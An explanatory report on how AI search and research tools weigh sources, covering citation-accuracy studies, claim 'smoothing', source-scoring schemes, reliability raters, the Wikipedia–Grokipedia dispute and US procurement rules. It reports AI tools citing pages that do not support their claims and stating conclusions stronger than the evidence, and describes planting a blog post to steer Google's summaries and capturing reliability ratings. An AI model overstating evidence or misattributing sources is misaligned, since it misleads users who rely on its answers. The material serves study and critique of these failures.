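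Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a camera, editing program or publisher attaches a provenance record to a file and signs it cryptographically. Anyone can check whose key signed the file, whether the file has changed since, and which edits the signing software recorded. If Le Point had signed all its videos, a chatbot could have noticed that the video impersonating the magazine had no signature.

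A valid signature makes it nearly certain that the signer issued the content, but it doesn't show that the content is true. A ministry can sign a false statement, and a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. A missing signature usually means little, because most publishers don't sign their files and many websites strip signatures from uploaded files.

### How often citations support the answer

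Citing, the final step, is the one existing tools already perform, and researchers measured it repeatedly in 2026. The simplest failure is a link to a page that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten tools, mostly from 2025, had probably never existed. They judged this by whether the Internet Archive had a copy, so a real page that nobody archived would count as invented. Letting newer models check their own links cut the share of dead links to under 1%.

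A working link often leads to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the facts attributed to them.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may be harsh, because the judge, another model, marked uncertain cases as unsupported, and a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. That could explain some of the low scores, but it's less likely to explain such a steep fall.

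*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Of 1,609 summaries, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the passages they linked to. Oumi, which ran the test, sells claim-checking models. It compared each summary only with the linked passages, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page counted as unsupported. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the answer key was wrong.

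On 158 questions that Oumi tested twice, the summaries became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, going from 89% to 94% correct. But among the correct summaries, the share with an unsupported claim rose from 42% to 60%. (The New York Times article on the test, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives 37% and 56%, which are shares of all 158 summaries.)

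An answer can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google named Germain first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited the championship. A citation check would pass that answer because the blog post supports it.

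Tools also turn mixed evidence into firm conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. To measure it, they use one model to collect everything in a report's cited documents that supports a conclusion, and another to collect everything that limits or contradicts it. A third then rates how far the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially too strong, with the range across four sets of questions.

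| System | Conclusions stronger than the evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Smoothing is a serious fault in a truth-seeking model because it hides disagreement between sources that the model should weigh. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the cited pages in full can reduce smoothing, but Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

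Many of these errors arise when one model passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems. Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences checked, while one that summarised all of a search's results did so in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the model that assembled them. Telling that model to ignore uncited notes, and giving it original passages instead of other models' summaries, raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%.

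A model may also cite a source other than the one it got a statement from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model and found that its decision to add a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the support for some claims was on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or on a page that the search returned but the answer never cited. A system could avoid this by recording which passage supports each claim when it finds the evidence, instead of adding citations afterwards.

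### When the pages disagree

*ConflictScore* checks whether an answer acknowledges disagreement. A model splits the answer into claims and labels whether each retrieved document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged across claims.

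All documents count equally. In the dam example, eight pages support the claim and the gauge contradicts it, so the second score is 1/9, or 0.11. This low score makes the claim look nearly settled, although the gauge should be enough to reject it.

The conflict labels still improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.60 with ordinary retrieval, 83.87 when told to use the evidence carefully, and 85.03 when it was given the conflict labels and answered again. Where the labels showed a conflict, the second attempt corrected 25 of 39 wrong answers and made 7 of 182 right answers wrong. One of those 7 was about chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling it are illegal but chewing it is not. The model switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages supported it.

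Rating the documents' trustworthiness first raised the score only slightly further, to 85.19, a gain of one or two questions out of nearly 800. This small gain is weak evidence against using source reliability, because the same small model supplied the ratings and the test isn't designed around planted lies.

### Scoring sources so that honesty pays

A website that wants to appear in AI summaries will write whatever gets it included. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a rule for choosing pages under which careful, honest reporting should be a site's best strategy. It scores each page as follows:

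1. Write a summary from other pages and split it into claims. The page then can't influence the claims on which the system judges it.
2. Record whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. Measure how often the page agrees with another page about the same claim, and subtract how often their positions match on two different claims.
4. Average this over the other pages, and leave the page out of the final summary if its score is below a threshold.

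The subtraction removes credit for agreement that would have happened whatever was true. Suppose half the claims are true and two honest pages are each right 90% of the time. Their verdicts on the same claim agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and their verdicts on different claims agree with probability 0.5, so the score is 0.32. Two pages that contradict every claim always agree, whether their verdicts are on the same claim or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

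In general, let π be the share of claims that are true, and let η be the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If both pages address every claim, the expected score is

2π(1 − π)η₁η₂.

A site that misreports what it knows can only lower η, so honesty gives the highest expected score as long as the other pages are informative on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that as the number of claims grows, checking claims and reporting them honestly does at least as well as any other strategy, and strictly better than writing without checking. The result requires that inclusion be worth more to the site than checking costs.

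They also give a bound for a limited number of claims, but it can require many claims. If the threshold is 0.1 away from the expected scores of both honest and dishonest pages, it takes about 1,350 claims to keep the possible loss from honesty below a tenth of the value of inclusion. This is a worst case, but one news story won't contain nearly that many.

The proofs assume that pages make their errors independently, so the system has to remove near-copies first. They also assume that the pages are informative, which matters even more. Suppose half the claims are true, six of eight pages reverse the truth (η = −0.8), and two are honest (η = 0.8). The deceptive pages then score 0.14 each and the honest ones −0.23. At the experiments' threshold of 0.06, the summary would draw only on the deceptive pages.

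The stronger guarantee, that honesty beats every dishonest strategy, covers only pages that misreport at least a chosen share of claims. If a page reverses a fraction φ of its positions, its score is multiplied by 1 − 2φ, so a page that is honest about 19 claims and lies about one keeps 90% of its score. Jiang and colleagues treat such small deviations as a secondary concern, but they are enough for a patient adversary with one important lie to tell.

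In the main tests, each question came with five sources that had the right answer and two that had a wrong one. Filtering the sources raised accuracy from 25% to 72% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 16% to 77% on a second set. Keeping only claims with majority support gave 39% and 38%. However, a model wrote all the sources and based the accurate ones on a single reference answer, so the accurate sources agreed with each other by design. On the web, sources that repeat the same account are often the ones spreading deliberate falsehoods.

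Jiang and colleagues also concede that if a claim appears on ten pages and its opposite appears on one equally good page, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the single page. The system would need outside knowledge, such as the sources' reputations.

### Storing verified claims

Checking claims is expensive. The method of Jiang and colleagues costs about seven cents per question, and *ConflictScore* compares every claim with every document, so checking 20 claims against 50 documents takes 1,000 comparisons. Storing the results and reusing them would be cheaper than repeating the checks.

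*Improving Truth-Seeking in LLMs*, a proposal submitted to the forum LessWrong by a physician and drug developer, describes a store of claims that a model would consult before answering any question. Nobody has built the store, and the forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against machine-assisted writing. Each entry would carry a confidence level, its sources and a history of changes. Rival theories could coexist in the store, and a failed drug trial would lower confidence in a theory without removing the theory. The store would let a model keep corrections between conversations, which current models mostly don't do.

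The most debatable feature is a "ratchet", which makes an entry harder to overturn as confidence in it grows. Under ordinary probability theory, a more confident entry already takes stronger evidence to overturn. An entry at 0.95 has odds of 19, and contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 lowers it to 0.16. If the ratchet changed that ratio to 1/10, the entry would fall only to 0.66. This protection might help against floods of weak evidence, but merging copies does that without discounting good evidence. The post would give the strongest protection to bedrock principles such as the core laws of classical physics, which relativity and quantum mechanics have shown to be approximations.

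Somebody also has to do the verifying. The post suggests automatic checks for easy cases and human review or public comment for difficult ones. Reviewers would be as short of time as fact-checkers are, and adversaries can take part in public comment.

Copies of a false entry could also appear to confirm it. Under the post's plan, the same store would supply Grokipedia, so a mistake would reach the encyclopedia as well as the model's answers. Other websites would copy the mistake, and the next search would find their pages. Unless the system recognised these pages as copies, it would become more confident in the mistake.

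Removing an error is easier if the store keeps the evidence behind each entry, not just a verdict. Suppose it had recorded a probability of 0.88 for the dam's collapse, along with the two origins and their ratios. If the agency later admitted inventing the interview, the system could divide the odds by 10, return to 0.43, and correct every other entry that relied on the interview. If the store had recorded only that the claim was "verified", someone would have to reinvestigate it from the beginning.

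## Deciding whose judgements of reliability to build in

In the dam example, a news agency's interview had a likelihood ratio of 10 and an anonymous post had a ratio of 3. Developers can estimate only some such numbers from known outcomes, so they borrow judgements of reliability from commercial raters, Wikipedia's editors or panels of people with opposed politics, or they write their own rules. Whoever supplies the judgements gains influence over the model's conclusions, so governments and political movements have begun to fight over those judgements.

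### Raters and panels

Commercial raters such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check have scored thousands of news sites, and a developer can use their scores immediately. But each score covers a whole outlet, new sites have none, and raters must make debatable choices about whose opinion counts.

*AI Struggles to Detect False Information*, in which the rating company Ad Fontes Media describes its own work, gives an example. The company rates statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false), partly by how widely people accept them. The table uses the company's rough estimates of American opinion and shows what happens when the raters defer to climate scientists on scientific questions.

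| Statement | Americans who accept it | Rating from public opinion | Rating after deferring to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| The climate is getting warmer | 72% | 2 | 1 |
| Human activity is the cause | 57% | 3 | 1 |
| We need to cut carbon emissions | 52% | 3 | 3 |

Deferring to scientists moves the third statement from "uncertain" to "true". The fourth stays at 3 because it also involves economics and geopolitics. That is a sensible limit on deference, but a rater has to set it again for vaccines, abortion and gun violence. Ad Fontes acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree with some of its decisions.

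To limit its own bias, Ad Fontes has three analysts rate each article, one from the left, one from the right and one from the centre. If the left-leaning analyst rates an article half a point too high and the right-leaning one rates it half a point too low, the errors cancel, but an error that all three share stays in the rating. In early 2003, a panel drawn from both American parties might well have agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Ad Fontes also balances its panels by American politics, which may not help with articles about a border dispute in the Caucasus. Community Notes also looks for agreement between opposed camps, so it is vulnerable to errors that both camps share.

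### What agreement between raters proves

A developer can also pool several raters' scores, so that one company's mistakes matter less. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings and found that they generally correlated strongly. They then combined the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 web domains using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues took their reliability scores for Learn2Discern from these combined scores.

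The agreement shows that the raters are measuring something in common, but not that they are measuring reliability. Suppose an outlet's score is the sum of its true reliability, a bias that all raters share, and the individual rater's random error. If the three are unrelated, each row below produces a correlation of 0.8 between any two raters.

| Variation due to reliability | Due to shared bias | Due to random error | One rater's correlation with reliability | Many pooled raters' correlation with reliability |
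|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pooling removes the random errors but keeps the shared bias. The last row is an extreme case, since careful raters very likely learn something about reliability. The second row is quite plausible. Raters might all reward outlets for publishing corrections and naming their owners, which a well-funded fake newspaper could also do. Principal component analysis also tends to give less weight to a rater who disagrees with the others, even when that rater is right.

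To find out which row is closest to reality, researchers would have to check a sample of each outlet's claims against measurements, court records or later events, rather than collect more ratings of the same kind.

### Wikipedia, Grokipedia and the fight over sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors argue about which outlets to cite, and record verdicts such as "generally unreliable". Anyone can read the arguments and join in. These verdicts affect language models, because developers train models on Wikipedia and search tools retrieve its pages.

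Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argues that it has adopted a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" worldview. DiResta recounts in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Sanger thinks partisan bias explains why editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. Sanger wants Wikipedia to abolish its source "blacklists", name its most powerful editors, and allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints.

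DiResta, a researcher who has been a target in this dispute, replies that the critics want to rehabilitate outlets that spread discredited stories, such as the claim that Joe Biden's side stole the 2020 election. Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing how often accepted and rejected outlets make factual errors would help show how much each explanation accounts for editors' decisions. If a rejected outlet made no more errors than an accepted one, Sanger's explanation would look stronger.

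Grokipedia, xAI's rival to Wikipedia, launched with 855,279 articles and no human editors. Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared its sources with Wikipedia's, and DiResta reports their early results. About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have deprecated, meaning that editors should normally avoid them. Among articles on controversial subjects, 85.3% cited at least one "generally unreliable" source, compared with 53% on Wikipedia.

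The comparison judges both encyclopedias by Wikipedia's own verdicts on sources, so Wikipedia was always likely to do better. It measures how far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia's rules, which matters only if those rules track accuracy. Counting bad sources per article also penalises long articles, which have more chances to include one.

Some of the most striking figures are a tiny share of all citations. Grokipedia cited the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times and the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, out of roughly 43 million citations. An article about Stormfront could also reasonably cite the forum to show what its members wrote. A better test would check whether claims in either encyclopedia that rest on disputed sources are true.

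Grokipedia's entry on DiResta said that a Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which DiResta says never happened. Grokipedia corrected the entry about two weeks after DiResta reported the error to the chatbot. One person's experience doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows how a false story can pass from a political dispute into a reference work.

Mantzarlis also found that most of Grokipedia copies or lightly paraphrases Wikipedia, so agreement between the two usually adds little evidence.

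### The US government's requirement

In the United States, truth-seeking is now a condition for selling language models to the federal government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and its text appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). ("Woke" is a mostly critical term for progressive views on race and gender.) It directs agencies to buy only models that developers built according to two principles:

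- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless users ask for these judgements or can easily see them.

The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. These were factual errors caused by a developer's choices. But the order also treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading case of ideology, and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of it. Researchers can test some claims about these subjects, such as whether employers treat identical applications differently by race, so classifying the concepts as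 ideology in advance fits poorly with the order's demand for scientific inquiry.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask how a model handles contradictory information, or request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Neither the order nor the guidance names trusted sources or sets a score that a model must reach.

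The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then spent months drafting a standard contract clause. The final version dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

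Another proposal, on AI accuracy, reaches beyond government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed the policy on 1 July 2026. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies whose chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives" might be breaking the law. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) summarises the theory that, because customers expect the most accurate answers possible, a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers towards another goal.

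### Official truth and built-in views

Critics fear that such rules let the government decide what is true, the same danger that critics of *Truthful AI* saw in its proposed certification bodies. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller adds that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify a single deceived customer.

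Vague wording makes the danger worse. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that officials could still use the GSA clause to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

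Enforcement can also be selective. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint by Hickok's organisation and others that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. The administration nevertheless kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok also objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable.

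Supporters of the rules can reply that unelected developers already build a view into their models. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), summarises a Washington Post test of chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only right-leaning ones.

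These figures support the reply, but they don't show that any answer was false, since the evidence on some questions may favour one side. A model also picks up views from its training text, so it can be slanted without its developers intending it. The order's neutrality principle covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally.

The government's case is strongest on disclosure. A reader who knows that a newspaper supports a party can discount its stories about that party, but a chatbot's users can't adjust for instructions they never see. The order allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. Disclosure helps users whatever their politics, without an official having to decide which answers are true.

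### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models' behaviour. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to take an objective point of view and express uncertainty when they have it.

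| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Confidence should follow evidence and reasoning, even against official scientific or government bodies | Answers should be accurate and rest on evidence and reliable sources |
| **Contested questions** | Give balanced information and usually withhold personal opinions, but state clear facts plainly | Describe the significant views fairly, with attention in proportion to their support |
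| **Source quality** | Trust established tools unless they seem faulty, and be sceptical of unreliable websites | Give more weight to views that reliable sources support, and avoid overemphasising fringe ones |

The two sets of rules would mostly lead to the same answers, but they could differ when official bodies are wrong. In 1543, the constitution's rule would have let LatGPT side with Copernicus against the Church if the astronomical evidence was good enough. Under the Model Spec, much would have depended on whether the Church counted as a reliable source on astronomy. However, letting a model disagree with official bodies is risky, because a model that judges evidence badly could reject sound medical advice.

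Neither document lists reliable outlets or gives a procedure for rating them. In practice, the developer's training data and graders therefore mostly determine which outlets the model treats as reliable, and outsiders usually can't see either. Developers can apply their own rules quickly and consistently, but they have a conflict of interest when their model weighs news reports about them. xAI's plan to have Grok rewrite its training corpus would give a developer's judgements even more influence.

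### The risk of a single trusted system

These choices will matter more if people stop checking other sources. In October 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that chatbots could become the default source of facts within a decade. A Pew survey found that 10% of Americans already use them this way. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he expects common errors to become rarer as companies connect models to search and data tools. Wikipedia went through a similar change, and many people who once distrusted it now treat it as authoritative.

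Narayanan does not think this outcome is inevitable or necessarily desirable. "Virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, would go to chatbots, while journalists concentrated on contested questions and storytelling. The boundary between simple and contested questions is less clear than this suggests. NPR's question about the Michigan candidates sounded simple, but ChatGPT used a site promoting one of them to answer it.

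If everyone relied on one system, an adversary who controlled its reliability ratings could mislead them all. Suppose three outlets are right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, and the adversary has the system rate them as 90% reliable. Each outlet's likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 9. If all three assert a false claim that the system had given a probability of 0.2, and the system treats them as independent, the claim's probability rises to 0.99. The system's reasoning would be correct at every step, so nobody could find the fault without checking the ratings.

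Having several systems changes the risk of capture. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being captured in a given year.

| | Chance that someone captures at least one | Chance that everyone is misled | Average share of users misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent systems with equal numbers of users | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Competition doesn't reduce the average share of people misled in this example, but it leaves nine other systems that disagree with the captured one, so people have a chance to notice. A single system would also be a more valuable target, so its chance of capture would probably be higher than 5%.

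The benefit disappears if all ten systems license their ratings from the same company. Anyone who gained control of that company could then mislead users of all ten, and the matching answers would look like independent confirmation.

Competing systems can also sort people by politics. DiResta tested the answer engine on Trump's network Truth Social and found that it cited almost only Fox News and a few other right-leaning outlets. It still correctly answered that the 2020 election wasn't stolen, because the Fox articles it cited acknowledged this. Narrow sourcing doesn't always produce false answers, but people who use only such a system won't see the disagreements that make competition useful.

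### Letting outsiders inspect the judgements

Narayanan wants journalists to have a "seat at the table" when AI companies design their algorithms, and compares this to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. Hickok proposes independent evaluations of models that the government buys, and a public channel for reporting the models' errors. The current guidance allows complaints to go only to the vendor.

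Outsiders can inspect some models more closely than others. The GSA clause distinguishes "open-weight" models, whose parameters are public, from "fully open" ones, whose training data and code are public too. Only a fully open model would let researchers check whether state media or copied press releases make up much of its training text.

A developer could also keep reliability ratings in a separate file instead of training them into the model. Users could then replace one rater's ratings with another's and see whether the answer changed. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2 before a single source asserts it. If rater A considers the source 90% reliable on yes-or-no questions, the probability rises to 0.69. If rater B considers it 60% reliable, the probability rises to 0.27. A user shown both results could see that the answer depends mainly on whom to trust, and which rating to investigate.

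Rating outlets works only for evidence that the model reads while answering, because the model may keep no usable record of where it learned a claim in pretraining. Adversaries can also use public ratings to choose which outlets to buy or impersonate. Secret ratings would make that harder, but outsiders couldn't check them for errors or political pressure.
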